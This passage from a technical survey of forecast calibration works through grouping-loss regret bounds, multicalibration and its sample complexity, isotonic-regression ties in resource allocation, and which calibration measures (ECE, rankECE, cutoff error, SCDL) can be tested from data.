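The rain model from the first section has both kinds. It forecasts 0.4 on half of all days, when the true chance of rain is 0.1 in spring and 0.3 in autumn. On the other days it forecasts 0.6, and the true chance is 0.7 or 0.9. A user who loses 0.25 for a false alarm and 0.75 for a miss has a threshold of 0.25, and so acts every day on the raw forecasts. Recalibration turns 0.4 into 0.2, so the user stops acting on those days, which reduces the average loss by 0.025 per day. Not acting is right in spring but wrong in autumn, when the chance of 0.3 is above the threshold. Knowing the season would reduce the average loss by another 0.0125 per day, so recalibration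 removes two thirds of this user's regret.

### Bounds on the grouping regret

As before, let A be the loss from a false alarm, B the loss from a miss, t = A / (A + B) the threshold, and c the true frequency among cases with the same forecast. After recalibration, the user makes the wrong choice only when a case's true probability q and c are on opposite sides of t. Each wrong choice adds (A + B) · |q − t| to the expected loss.

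The grouping loss GL is the variance of q among cases with the same forecast. It doesn't determine how many cases lie on the wrong side, or how far from the threshold they are, so it only confines the regret to a range. Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that

(A + B) · max(0, GL − V) ≤ grouping regret ≤ ½ (A + B) · (√(GL + (c − t)²) − |c − t|),

where V = (1 − c)(c − t) if c is at least t, and V = c(t − c) otherwise.

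In the example, each kind of mistake has a loss of 1, so A + B = 2. Both c and t are 0.5, which makes V zero, and GL is 0.4² = 0.16. The lower bound is 2 · 0.16 = 0.32 and the upper bound is √0.16 = 0.40. The actual regret of 0.4 equals the upper bound.

For these payoffs, both bounds have a short proof because the grouping regret is the average distance between q and 0.5. This average can't exceed the standard deviation, which is 0.40 here, and equals it when every case is equally far from 0.5, as in the example. The lower bound holds because q is never more than 0.5 away from 0.5, so (q − 0.5)² is at most half of |q − 0.5|. The average distance is therefore at least twice the variance, or 0.32.

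A different mix of cases reaches the lower bound. If the event were impossible in 32% of cases, certain in another 32% and an even chance in the remaining 36%, the variance would again be 0.16. But a user who knew the true probabilities would earn only 0.82, because they could do no better than guess in the even-chance cases.

### Why the threshold matters

The next table uses the same forecast and cases but varies the user's threshold, t. A false alarm now carries a loss of t and a miss a loss of 1 − t, so A + B = 1 and the figures for a threshold of 0.5 are half those above.

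| Threshold | Lower bound | Actual grouping regret | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.4 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.08 |

When every forecast is 0.5, a user with a threshold below 0.5 acts on every case. If the threshold is above 0.1, this is a mistake for the cases whose true probability is 0.1, though the mistake does less harm the closer the threshold is to 0.1. At a threshold of 0.1 or below, acting on every case is right, so the grouping loss does not make the decisions worse, even though every forecast is off by 0.4.

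V is the largest variance that can be harmless in this way. In the cancer example from the first section, a calibrated forecast of 0.6 covers one subgroup in which everyone has cancer and another in which 20% do. If a biopsy is worthwhile above a risk of 20%, nobody loses by treating the two subgroups alike. Here V is 0.4 · 0.4 = 0.16, which equals the grouping loss. With any greater variance around the same average, some patients would have a risk below 20% but still be sent for a biopsy.

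When c equals t, V is zero and any variation causes some loss. Miscalibration follows the opposite pattern, because taking the wrong action for a whole group does little harm when c is near the threshold. Recalibration therefore matters most to users when it changes their decisions for groups far from the threshold, and a model that separates cases better matters most for groups close to it.

Good performance at one threshold is weak evidence of good performance at others. Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2022) construct a calibrated classifier that has the best possible accuracy even though every forecast differs from the true probability. Accuracy depends only on which side of 0.5 each forecast falls, so a user with a threshold of 0.3 could still incur substantial losses with this classifier.

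Nobody knows the true probabilities, so forecasters can only estimate a minimum for the grouping loss. The lower bound on regret still holds with this estimate, apart from sampling error. The upper bound may be too low, because any grouping loss that the estimate misses would raise it. Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimate the regret as the midpoint of the two bounds, and they tested this estimate on hate-speech classifiers.

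### The case for calibration, and for a better model

Defenders of calibration can accept all of this because, as the previous section explained, no rule based only on the forecast can beat best responding to its recalibrated version. The user in the example who sees only 0.5 has therefore made no avoidable mistake. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) treats having no swap regret as the meaning of calibration for people who rely solely on the forecasts. *Proper Calibeating* (2026) extends the comparison to rules that also use other information about each case. Regret is higher when that information is finer, because the user's decisions are compared with a larger set of rules.

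The disagreement is therefore about what to compare a decision with. Calibration is the right standard for someone who buys forecasts from a supplier and sees only the numbers. A hospital that also has the patients' records could make better decisions by using them, so zero regret compared with the best rule that uses only the forecast is not very reassuring.

The direct way to reduce grouping loss is to use a model that ranks cases better. *Predicting accurate probabilities with a ranking loss* (2012) proves that isotonic regression recovers the true probabilities if the model's scores have the highest AUC the features allow. In the example, the constant forecast has an AUC of 0.5 and the best possible is 0.9. No general formula gives the number of labels needed for this improvement, because it depends on how hard it is to learn which features separate the cases.

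It takes less work to keep the model and divide the cases into regions with similar features. The forecaster then replaces each forecast with the frequency of the event among held-out cases with the same forecast in the same region. Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that, if these frequencies are known exactly, this never lowers the expected payoff and never raises the grouping loss. Imperfect regions can still raise the payoff. Suppose that in the example one region contains 80% of the cases with probability 0.1 and 20% of those with probability 0.9, and the other region contains the rest. The new forecasts are 0.26 and 0.74, and the payoff rises from 0.5 to 0.74. But with ten regions, each frequency is estimated from only about a tenth of the labels, so very fine regions give unreliable forecasts.

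### Bias within groups, and multicalibration

Among people given the same forecast, true risk can vary with characteristics such as age or place of treatment. Okoroafor (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle*, describes a hospital that uses a risk score to choose patients for follow-up visits. The score can be calibrated over all patients but too high for one group and too low for another. Suppose a quarter of the patients with a score of 0.3 attend a clinic where the true risk at that score is 0.6, while the risk for the rest is 0.2. The average risk is 0.3, so the score is calibrated for these patients as a whole. But if the hospital offers visits only to patients with scores above 0.4, it offers none to the patients at that clinic, even though their true risk is above the threshold.

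*When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* (Hansen, Devic and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2019 finding by Obermeyer and colleagues that risk predictions for selecting patients for extra care had different calibration errors for different racial groups. When the same threshold applies to everybody, such errors can give these groups unequal access to care.

Recalibrating each group separately works if the groups are few and don't overlap. But an older patient at the clinic belongs to two groups, and separate corrections would give this patient two different forecasts. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proposed a solution in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017), which introduced multicalibration. In the version that recent papers use, a forecast f is multicalibrated to within ε for a collection of groups if, for every group G in it,

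Σ | E[ 1{X in G} · 1{f(X) = v} · (v − Y) ] | ≤ ε,

where the sum runs over all forecast values v. The left side is the ECE within the group multiplied by the group's share of the population. A group with 1% of the population can never exceed 0.01, however bad its forecasts are, so protecting small groups requires a very small ε.

The original algorithm searches for a group and a forecast value where the forecasts are biased on average, corrects those forecasts and repeats until no large bias remains. The result depends heavily on which groups the forecaster lists. Hansen and colleagues point out that nearly any imperfect model fails for some group, such as the set of cases it gets wrong. The constant forecast of 0.5 would be perfectly multicalibrated for age groups if every age group contained equal numbers of cases with true probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, but its regret would still be 0.4.

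Multicalibration also needs more data. Ordinary calibration to within ε takes on the order of 1/ε² labels, because it can be achieved by always predicting the base rate, which requires estimating only one average. For a fixed number k of groups, one can divide people into at most 2^k cells by the groups they belong to and estimate an average in each. The number of labels still grows as 1/ε², but with a factor of 2^k, which is about 1,000 for ten groups and a million for twenty.

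Collina and colleagues prove in *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) that the number of samples needed rises to 1/ε³ if the number of groups grows as ε shrinks, even very slowly. They construct groups for which any multicalibrated forecast must be close to the true probabilities, which rules out coarse forecasts. *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (2026) gives the rates for forecasts of several linked quantities.

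| Guarantee | Order of labels needed | Increase when ε is halved |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration overall | 1/ε² | 4 times |
| Multicalibration, fixed number of groups | 1/ε² | 4 times |
| Multicalibration, growing number of groups | 1/ε³ | 8 times |
| The same for a mean and its mean absolute deviation | 1/ε⁴ | 16 times |
| The same for mean, variance and skewness | 1/ε⁵ | 32 times |

These rates omit constants and logarithmic factors, so they don't give the size of an actual held-out set. But they show how much the theory has improved, since the algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues needs on the order of 1/ε⁷ labels by the same measure.

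A collection can also be too large to list, such as all groups that a small decision tree over patient features can describe. Okoroafor measures the richness of such a collection by its VC dimension d. A learner with unlimited computing power needs on the order of 1/ε³ + d/ε² labels. A learner that can only search the groups through a standard training routine needs about d/ε³ once d is at least about 1/ε. Okoroafor's algorithm achieves this rate. Under a mild assumption, it also gives the same patient the same score every time, while several earlier methods draw the score at random. For some collections, computing the multicalibration error of an existing forecast is harder than learning a multicalibrated one, which makes it difficult for a regulator to check a hospital's model.

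In practice, multicalibration often adds little to ordinary recalibration. Hansen and colleagues ran two multicalibration algorithms more than 40,000 times on five tabular datasets, each with 10 to 20 overlapping groups. For models that were already well calibrated, the worst group's calibration error fell by at most about 0.01 on four datasets and by 0.03 to 0.07 on the fifth, which contains mortgage applications. On that fifth dataset, a neural network's worst-group error was lowest when the researchers held back 40% of the training data for multicalibration, but this reduced accuracy by about 2%.

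The gains were larger for images and text. For one model that classifies tissue images, the worst-group error fell from 0.07 to 0.02. For a language model that detects toxic comments, it fell from 0.060 to 0.043, but isotonic regression reduced it to 0.032 without using any information about the groups. It would make sense to try isotonic regression first and check the error in each group. Another obstacle, according to *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026), is that the algorithms round the forecasts to a limited set of values at every step, which discards some of the model's information.

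### Ties when places are limited

Isotonic regression creates ties by pooling neighbouring scores. For a user with a fixed threshold, a tie matters only if the true probabilities of the tied cases lie on both sides of the threshold. When the number of places is fixed instead, they may run out in the middle of a large block of tied cases. According to *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (2024), the usual practice is to give the places to the people with the highest forecasts, but this rule doesn't determine which of the tied people get the remaining places.

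Suppose a treatment programme has 100 places left and 200 patients are next in line. The original model gives 100 of them a score of 0.33, and their true risk is 0.35. The other 100 have a score of 0.28 and a true risk of 0.25. If isotonic regression pools the two scores, all 200 get a forecast of about 0.3. Drawing lots would then treat, on average, 30 patients who would have the event without treatment, whereas following the original scores would treat 35. Pooling loses a seventh of the potential benefit from these places, but it raises the Brier score for these patients by only about 0.002, so the loss would be easy to miss from that score alone.

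Isotonic regression is more likely to give two different scores the same forecast when there are fewer held-out labels. With 20 labels at each score, the lower score has at least as many events as the higher one about 30% of the time by chance, and both then get the same forecast. With 300 labels at each score, this happens less than 1% of the time.

One defence of pooling is that it corrects mistakes in the ranking. The theorem of Berta and colleagues on the ROC curve implies that, on the held-out labels, breaking ties within a block at random does at least as well on average as following the original scores. The scikit-learn library's guide, *Probability calibration*, similarly suggests treating the ties as within the uncertainty of the model's predictions. These arguments are convincing when the held-out set is large but much weaker when it is small, because the labels may then contradict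 the scores only by chance.

Sood (2025), in *Calibration Where It Counts*, proposes checking each block. One check is to take all pairs of a positive and a negative case in the block and count how often the positive case had the higher original score. A share well above one half would mean that the tie hides a useful ranking. This check needs fresh labels. On the labels used for fitting, the share can never exceed one half, because the algorithm forms blocks where positive labels become less frequent as the score rises. Sood suggests that detecting a difference Δ between two true frequencies, with error probability δ, requires roughly ln(1/δ)/Δ² labels. For the 200 patients, Δ is 0.1, and with δ = 0.05 the formula gives about 300 labels. A difference of 0.02 would require about 7,500.

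Where a tie seems unjustified, Sood recommends smoother fits. One version averages the labels over nearby scores before applying isotonic regression. Another requires the fitted curve to rise by a minimum amount near the thresholds that users care about, if the labels support a difference there. Sood reports no experiments with these methods, so it isn't clear how much they help. Platt scaling and centred isotonic regression also avoid most or all ties, but they have the weaker calibration guarantees described earlier.

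An even simpler solution, which needs no additional labels, is to use the isotonic forecast as the probability and the original score to break ties. If the original order is uninformative, this does no worse on average than drawing lots. It could do worse if the original order is backwards, and some people may prefer a lottery near the cutoff for fairness.

### Payoffs that depend on more than the forecast outcome

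The decision tasks so far have payoffs that depend only on the action and on whether the event happens. But many decisions depend on how much the action changes the outcome. Suppose treatment would lower one patient's risk of dying from 90% to 85% and another's from 40% to 10%. A perfectly calibrated forecast of the risk without treatment ranks the first patient higher, but the second would benefit six times as much. Recalibration can't fix this because the forecast estimates risk without treatment, not the benefit of treatment. Estimating the benefit also requires outcomes under treatment, so labels from untreated patients aren't enough.

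*Precedence-Aware Resource Allocation* (2026) points out that even accurate estimates of the benefit don't guarantee a good allocation, because when places are limited, the ranking decides who gets them. If every estimate is too high by 0.1, the places still go to the right people, but much smaller errors give some places to the wrong people if they change the order near the cutoff.

The user may also know something that the model doesn't. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) concludes that calibration directly makes a forecast trustworthy for decisions only if the user has no relevant knowledge beyond the model's. A user who knows more has to combine the forecast with that knowledge, and calibration doesn't determine how. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023) proves that, with some perfectly calibrated forecasts, a user who decides optimally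 must sometimes, counterintuitively, be less inclined to act when the forecast or their own confidence is higher.

For example, a doctor's own confidence that a patient is ill may be low or high, and the model's forecast may be 0.4 or 0.6, with all four combinations equally common.

| Model's forecast | True probability, doctor's confidence low | True probability, doctor's confidence high |
|---|---|---|
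| 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.45 |

Each row averages to its forecast, so the model is calibrated. Patients are also ill more often when the doctor's confidence is high. With a payoff of 1 for each correct decision, the best rule is to treat when the forecast is 0.4 and confidence is high, or when the forecast is 0.6 and confidence is low. Its average payoff is 0.675. But under this rule, a higher forecast counts against treating a patient who already seems ill, which no doctor would expect. Among rules that never switch from treating to not treating as the forecast or the doctor's confidence rises, the best one treats everyone except patients for whom both are low, and its average payoff is 0.65.

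Calibrating the forecast separately for each level of the doctor's confidence would solve the problem, because the model would then output the four true probabilities. This is multicalibration with the doctor's confidence levels as the groups, and it requires a record of that confidence for every held-out case. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) also finds that when the model's confidence is perfectly aligned with the user's own, the best way to combine the two can be learned more efficiently.

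## Which kinds of calibration can be tested from data

In the examples so far, the true frequencies were known. In practice, a forecaster has to judge whether a model is calibrated from only a list of forecasts and outcomes. Rossellini and colleagues call a calibration measure testable if the error in estimating it shrinks to zero as the number n of test cases grows, at a rate that holds for every distribution of the data. A forecaster can then work out the necessary sample size before collecting data.

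### Why ECE is not testable

Suppose a model's rain forecasts vary between 0.49 and 0.51 and never repeat exactly. In one possible world, the coin-toss world, it rains with probability p whenever the model forecasts p, so the model is perfectly calibrated and its ECE is 0. In another, the hidden-rule world, each forecast value has a fixed outcome. It might always rain after a forecast of 0.501370286 and never after 0.501370287, with no visible pattern except that about half of all values lead to rain. The true frequency given the exact forecast is then 0 or 1, so the ECE is about 0.5.

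We can tell these worlds apart only if a forecast repeats. Two cases with the same forecast always have the same outcome in the hidden-rule world, but only about half the time in the coin-toss world. If the model rounds to nine decimals, there are about 20 million possible values in this range, and the first repeat typically comes after about 5,600 cases. With unlimited precision, no forecast repeats, so the outcomes look like coin tosses in both worlds, however large the sample.

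*A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) gives a lower bound on the resulting error for the squared version of ECE, E(f − c)², the calibration loss from the first section. In the example, the squared ECE is 0 in the coin-toss world and about 0.25 in the hidden-rule world. If the hidden rule is drawn at random, any estimator gives the same result on average in both worlds, so it must be off by at least about 0.125 in one of them. In general, if the model can output every value in some interval around p, the worst-case error is at least p(1 − p)/2, regardless of n.

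The same problem affects methods claimed to give a low ECE after recalibration. Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020) proved in *Distribution-free binary classification* that no injective correction (one that never maps two different scores to the same forecast) can guarantee calibration for every distribution, even with unlimited labels. Platt scaling, temperature scaling and beta calibration are injective, so none of them can have this guarantee.

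The proof turns a calibration guarantee into a confidence interval. If a corrected forecast h is within ε of the true frequency with probability 1 − α, then the interval from h − ε to h + ε contains the true frequency with that probability. An injective correction keeps all forecast values distinct, so the data can't rule out that a hidden rule determines each outcome, which would make the true frequency equal to the outcome. The interval must then contain the outcome, 0 or 1, with probability 1 − α. Gupta and colleagues show that, for some distribution, such an interval must have an average width of at least 0.5 − α. Since the interval is 2ε wide, ε must be at least 0.2 when α = 0.1.

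In 2025, Rossellini and colleagues extended this result to every sample size and every procedure, including those that train and recalibrate the model in a single step. If a procedure guarantees a small ECE with high probability for all distributions, its forecasts must usually be piecewise constant over most cases, with no more than n² different values. The theorem assumes that the features do not almost determine the outcomes. The n² limit fits the example, because a sample of n cases is unlikely to contain a repeated forecast if there are many more than n² equally likely values. For n = 10,000 the limit is 100 million values, but a continuous, strictly increasing curve applied to continuous scores still exceeds it.

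ECE can be tested for a model that outputs only a few values, such as whole percentages, by comparing each forecast value with the observed frequency at that value.

### The bias of binned estimates

Binning turns any forecast into one with few values, but the resulting estimate is of the binned forecast's ECE. This is never higher than the ECE of the original forecast and can be much lower, as the rain model with three bins showed. Sampling noise tends to raise the estimate, because in a finite sample the observed frequency in a bin differs from the average forecast by chance, and the estimate counts every such difference as miscalibration.

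Chatterjee and Barber calculate the effect of noise for the squared version. With K bins and n cases, the average estimate differs from the true binned value by at most K/n. For a perfectly calibrated model whose forecasts are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the estimate averages about K/(6n) instead of 0. On 1,000 test cases, the same model's ordinary binned ECE averages about 0.04 with 15 bins and about 0.10 with 100 bins. A reported ECE of 0.04 on 1,000 cases could therefore be entirely due to chance.

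The number of bins alone can also determine the result. For the earlier model that forecasts 50.01% on dry days and 49.99% on rainy ones, the binned ECE is 0 with any odd number of equal bins and about 0.5 with any even number. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2022) cites two experimental studies in which changing the number of bins changed which of two models looked better calibrated.

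For people who have to use bins, Błasiok and colleagues recommend shifting all the boundaries by the same random amount, computing the binned ECE, and adding the average bin width. Apart from sampling error, the sum is an upper bound on the distance from calibration, though the added width makes it larger than the usual binned ECE.

### Measures that a sample can estimate

Several alternatives to ECE differ from it only in how they add up the errors. Give each forecast value p a weight w(p) between −1 and 1, and consider the weighted average error

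E[ w(f(X)) · (Y − f(X)) ].

Each measure is the largest value of this average over a set of permitted weights. The table shows the results for the rain model from the first section. That model forecasts 0.4 and 0.6 equally often, and the true frequencies for those forecasts are 0.2 and 0.8.

| Measure | Permitted weights | Rain model |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | Any | 0.20 |
| Cutoff calibration error | 1 or −1 throughout one interval of forecasts, 0 elsewhere | 0.10 |
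| Smooth calibration error | Weights that never change faster than the forecast does | 0.02 |

For ECE, the weights −1 at 0.4 and 1 at 0.6 make both errors count in full. For smooth calibration error, the two weights can differ by at most 0.2, because the forecasts differ by 0.2. This restriction makes smooth calibration error testable. Under a hidden rule, neighbouring forecasts have opposite errors but almost the same weight, so the errors cancel.

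Błasiok and colleagues proposed distance from calibration as the standard for judging other calibration measures. It is the smallest value of E|f(X) − g(X)|, where f is the model's forecast and g can be any perfectly calibrated forecast. In the hidden-rule world, replacing every forecast with 0.5 changes each one by at most 0.01, so the model is nearly calibrated by this measure in both worlds. ECE, by contrast, is discontinuous, and a tiny change to the forecasts can move it from 0 to almost 0.5.

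However, the distance depends on which features are available, and a list of forecasts and outcomes doesn't contain them. If the features don't distinguish between days on which the rain model gives the same forecast, the nearest calibrated forecast is 0.5 every day, at a distance of 0.1. If they reveal which days will be rainy, one can raise the forecast from 0.4 to 0.6 on a tenth of all days, all dry, and lower it from 0.6 to 0.4 on another tenth, all rainy. It then rains on 40% of the days with a forecast of 0.4 and 60% of the days with a forecast of 0.6, so the new forecast is calibrated, and the average change is only 0.2 · 0.2 = 0.04. But every change made the forecast worse, so this distance is a poor measure of usefulness.

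The smaller number, 0.04, is the lower distance from calibration, the smallest distance consistent with the forecasts and outcomes alone. Błasiok and colleagues prove that smooth calibration error is within a constant factor of it. The true distance may be larger, but at most on the order of the square root of the lower distance. They also prove that no measure based only on forecasts and outcomes can bound the true distance more tightly. So a lower distance of 0.01 is compatible with a true distance of around 0.1.

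*Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance* (Qiao, 2026) shows that knowing the features doesn't solve the problem. Even when the whole distribution is known, computing the true distance exactly is NP-hard, so an efficient method is unlikely to exist. Estimating it to within ε takes at least on the order of √N/ε samples, where N is the number of distinct cases that can occur. About 1/ε³ samples are enough to avoid overestimating it, but underestimating it is the more dangerous error. Rossellini and colleagues call distance from calibration testable, which is correct for the lower distance and for smooth calibration error. The latter needs on the order of 1/ε² samples.

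### Estimating cutoff calibration error

Cutoff calibration error is the largest total bias over any interval I of forecast values:

max over I of | E[ (Y − f(X)) · 1{f(X) in I} ] |.

To estimate it, Rossellini and colleagues replace the expectation with the average over the sample. One can compute this by sorting the cases by forecast and keeping a running total of the errors. Here are the eight cases used earlier to illustrate isotonic regression, with the model's original scores as forecasts:

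| Forecast | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Label minus forecast | −0.05 | 0.80 | −0.30 | −0.45 | 0.45 | −0.65 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Running total | −0.05 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.45 | −0.20 | 0 | 0.05 |

The total bias over an interval is the difference between two running totals. The largest difference is between 0.75 and −0.20, over the four forecasts from 0.30 to 0.65. The estimate, which doesn't require choosing bins, is therefore 0.95/8, or about 0.12.

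With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate is within

(20 + √(2 ln(1/δ))) / √n

of the true value. For 95% confidence the numerator is about 22.4, so the margin is about 0.22 at n = 10,000, and a margin of 0.05 takes about 200,000 cases. As with the similar bound for isotonic regression, typical errors are much smaller. If the model is calibrated, the running total is a random walk. With 10,000 forecasts near 0.5, the estimate then averages about 0.008. To test whether a model is perfectly calibrated, one can therefore skip the general bound, simulate many sets of outcomes from the forecasts themselves, and see how often the simulated estimate is as large as the real one.

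### A measure based on neighbouring forecasts

In September 2026, Chatterjee and Barber proposed rankECE, which approximates the squared ECE without bins. If two cases had the same forecast p and independent outcomes Y and Y′, the average of (Y − p)(Y′ − p) would be exactly the squared calibration error at p. Exact repeats are rare, so they use neighbours in the sorted list instead:

rankECE = (1/n) Σ (Yᵢ − fᵢ)(Yᵢ₊₁ − fᵢ₊₁),

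where the cases are in order of their forecasts and i runs from 1 to n − 1. If the model is too low or too high over a stretch of forecasts, neighbouring errors tend to have the same sign and their products are positive. For the eight cases above, the sum is −0.76 and rankECE is −0.095, so they give no sign of miscalibration.

At n = 10,000, rankECE is within about 0.03 of its expected value with 95% confidence, for any distribution. That expected value never exceeds the squared ECE and falls below it by at most (V + 1)/n, where V is the total variation of the calibration error (the sum of all its rises and falls as the forecast goes from 0 to 1). V is very large under a hidden rule, so this bound does not contradict the impossibility result. For any fixed rule, rankECE converges to the squared ECE as n grows, but no sample size is large enough for all rules.

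Chatterjee and Barber give an example in which rankECE works better than binning. The forecasts are spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.8, and the true frequency alternates between 0.2 above and 0.2 below the forecast over 25 full cycles. The squared ECE is 0.04. With any ten bins, the squared binned ECE is at most 0.016, while the expected rankECE is at least 0.038 with 10,000 cases. In their tests on four sentiment classifiers, ten bins approximated the error well for two models and poorly for the other two. Using n/20 bins overestimated the error throughout, and rankECE was closer for all four.

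RankECE also provides a test of perfect calibration. For large samples, the test rejects calibration at the 5% level if

√n · rankECE / √(average of fᵢ²(1 − fᵢ)²) > 1.645.

With 10,000 forecasts near 0.5, this happens when rankECE exceeds 0.0041, which corresponds to a typical calibration error of about 0.064. A second version of the test controls false alarms at every sample size but detects less miscalibration. Neither version can confirm that a model is calibrated, because a model that passes may have an error too small or too irregular to detect.

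### The conflict with usefulness

A measure can be easy to estimate and still miss errors that matter to users, as the 50.01%/49.99% model showed for distance from calibration. Rossellini and colleagues give a version with unequal losses, in which an event happens in 75% of cases. The model forecasts slightly more than 0.75 when the event won't happen and slightly less than 0.75 when it will. These forecasts are all close to a constant 0.75, which would be calibrated, so the distance from calibration is again tiny. But a user with a loss of 0.75 for a false alarm and 0.25 for a miss would act only when the forecast is above 0.75, which is exactly when the event won't happen. The average loss is 0.25 · 0.75 from false alarms plus 0.75 · 0.25 from misses, or 3/8. Always acting would halve this loss, and acting only when the forecast is below 0.75 would remove it.

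Cutoff calibration error detects this fault, because the total bias on the interval from 0.75 to 1 is about 0.25 · 0.75 = 0.19. Rossellini and colleagues prove a bound for a user who chooses between two actions and whose losses for a false alarm and a miss add up to 1. Such a user gains at most twice the cutoff calibration error by applying a non-decreasing correction to the forecasts.

Corrections that are not non-decreasing may still gain more. In the example with 25 cycles, each stretch of errors in one direction contains 2% of the cases, so the cutoff calibration error is 0.02 · 0.2 = 0.004. A user with a threshold of 0.5 loses 0.033 on average compared with acting on the true frequencies, about four times the most that a non-decreasing correction could recover.

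Rossellini and colleagues defend this restriction by arguing that nobody would carry an umbrella only when the chance of rain is between 20% and 50%. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* objects that the restriction weakens the meaning of calibration and makes assumptions about a model's errors that are hard to verify. The paper also argues that monotone corrections overlook systematic over- or underconfidence. This seems mistaken, because the 0.4/0.6 rain model is underconfident, yet the correction it needs is increasing and its cutoff calibration error is a substantial 0.1. The restriction matters mainly when the calibration curve goes up and down, which may be uncommon in practice.

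### Why no measure does everything

*Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, published in May 2026, proves that no calibration measure can meet two requirements at once when users take the exact best response to each forecast. The first is to limit the swap regret of all such users in every task with payoffs between 0 and 1. The second is to tend to zero as the sample from a calibrated model grows.

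The proof uses a single example, in which a calibrated model's forecasts are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. The user faces the earlier number-naming task, where the payoff for naming a is 1 − (a − y)² and the best response is to name the forecast. In any finite sample all the forecasts are different, so in hindsight the user could have swapped each one for the outcome that followed it. Every forecast is at least 1/3 away from its outcome, so this would have raised the average payoff by at least 1/9. A measure that limits swap regret must therefore be at least 1/9 on every sample, although its true value is 0. The argument assumes the forecaster estimates the measure by applying it directly to the sample. Rossellini and colleagues allow any estimator, but the paper notes that the two requirements give the same bounds for the measures it discusses.

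In the paper's solution, the user rounds the forecast before choosing an action. The forecast is rounded at random to the multiple of 1/m just above or just below it, with probabilities chosen so that the rounded value equals the forecast on average. With m = 8, a forecast of 0.43 becomes 0.5 with probability 0.44 and 0.375 otherwise. Many cases then share each value, so their average outcome can be estimated.

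Let πⱼ be the share of cases rounded to j/m, and qⱼ the true frequency among them. The paper defines

SCDLₘ = max over i of [ Σ over j ≤ i of πⱼ · max(0, qⱼ − (i+1)/m) + Σ over j > i of πⱼ · max(0, i/m − qⱼ) ].

Here i/m plays the part of a user's threshold. The first sum covers forecasts at or below the threshold whose true frequency is above it, and the second covers the reverse. The formula ignores errors smaller than 1/m, which the rounding itself could have caused. Finer rounding increases SCDLₘ but lowers the rounding error 1/m, so the soft-binned calibration decision loss (SCDL) strikes a balance between them:

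SCDL = min over m = 2, 4, 8, … of max(SCDLₘ, 1/m).

For the 50.01%/49.99% model, the balance is at m = 128, and SCDL is 1/128, or about 0.008. Rounding to multiples of 1/128 changes about 99% of the forecasts to exactly 50%. It rains on half of those days, so a user with a threshold of 50% is no longer misled. The paper proves that users who round this way have swap regret of at most four times SCDL.

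The paper compares the measures by how fast their sampling error shrinks when the model is calibrated:

| Measure | Loss it limits | Sampling error | Cases needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDL | Any swap regret, with exact best response | Does not shrink | No number is enough |
| Smooth calibration error | None directly | n^(−1/2) | 4 times as many |
| Its square root | Any swap regret, with an adjusted response | n^(−1/4) | 16 times |
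| Cutoff calibration error | Loss against monotone corrections | n^(−1/2) | 4 times |
| Cutoff calibration error to a power of at most 2/3 | Any swap regret, with an adjusted response | n^(−1/3) at best | 8 times |
| Binned ECE with about n^(1/3) bins | Any swap regret, if users round | n^(−1/3) | 8 times |
| SCDL | Any swap regret, if users round | n^(−1/2) · log n | Slightly more than 4 times |

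Binned ECE has a slower rate because using more bins reduces rounding error but increases sampling error. With m bins, the rounding error is about 1/m and the sampling error about √(m/n), so setting m = n^(1/3) makes both about n^(−1/3). No measure that limits all swap regret can have a rate faster than n^(−1/2), so SCDL is within a logarithmic factor of the best possible rate. For users who choose among few actions, cutoff calibration error may be enough, since it also limits their swap regret up to a factor proportional to the number of actions.

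### Testing forecast distributions

PIT calibration is the easiest notion to test for forecasts of whole distributions. The forecaster computes the PIT value F(Y) for each case and applies any standard test of whether the values are uniform between 0 and 1. With 10,000 independent cases, the observed share of PIT values below any point is within about 0.014 of the true share, at all points at once, with 95% confidence. Marginal calibration can also be tested, by comparing two simple averages for every y: the average forecast probability of Y ≤ y and the observed share of outcomes at or below y.

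Threshold calibration reduces to the yes-or-no problem at each threshold t, because F(t) is the forecast probability that Y ≤ t. One can estimate the cutoff calibration error at each t, but not the ECE.

Testing auto-calibration requires comparing outcomes among cases with the same full forecast distribution, but most models never issue the same distribution twice, so the hidden-rule argument applies again. A forecaster can refute auto-calibration by showing that a weaker notion, such as PIT or marginal calibration, fails. Passing those checks doesn't establish auto-calibration, as the earlier rain example from Gneiting and Resin showed. If there are only a few distinct forecasts, as in that example, a forecaster can directly check the cases that share each forecast.

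Grouping forecasts by more information quickly leaves too few cases in each group. Strähl and Ziegel (2015), in *Cross-calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, study whether a forecast remains calibrated when a competitor's forecast is also known. In their simulation of a yes-or-no event, each of two forecasters names one of five probability ranges, which gives 25 combinations. A forecaster passes the test if, in every combination that occurs, the observed frequency falls inside the range that forecaster named. A forecaster who knew the true probabilities passed only 11% of the time with 10,000 cases and 85% with a million. The test makes no allowance for chance, and one that did would need fewer cases, but rare combinations would remain a problem.

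### Tests that allow continuous monitoring

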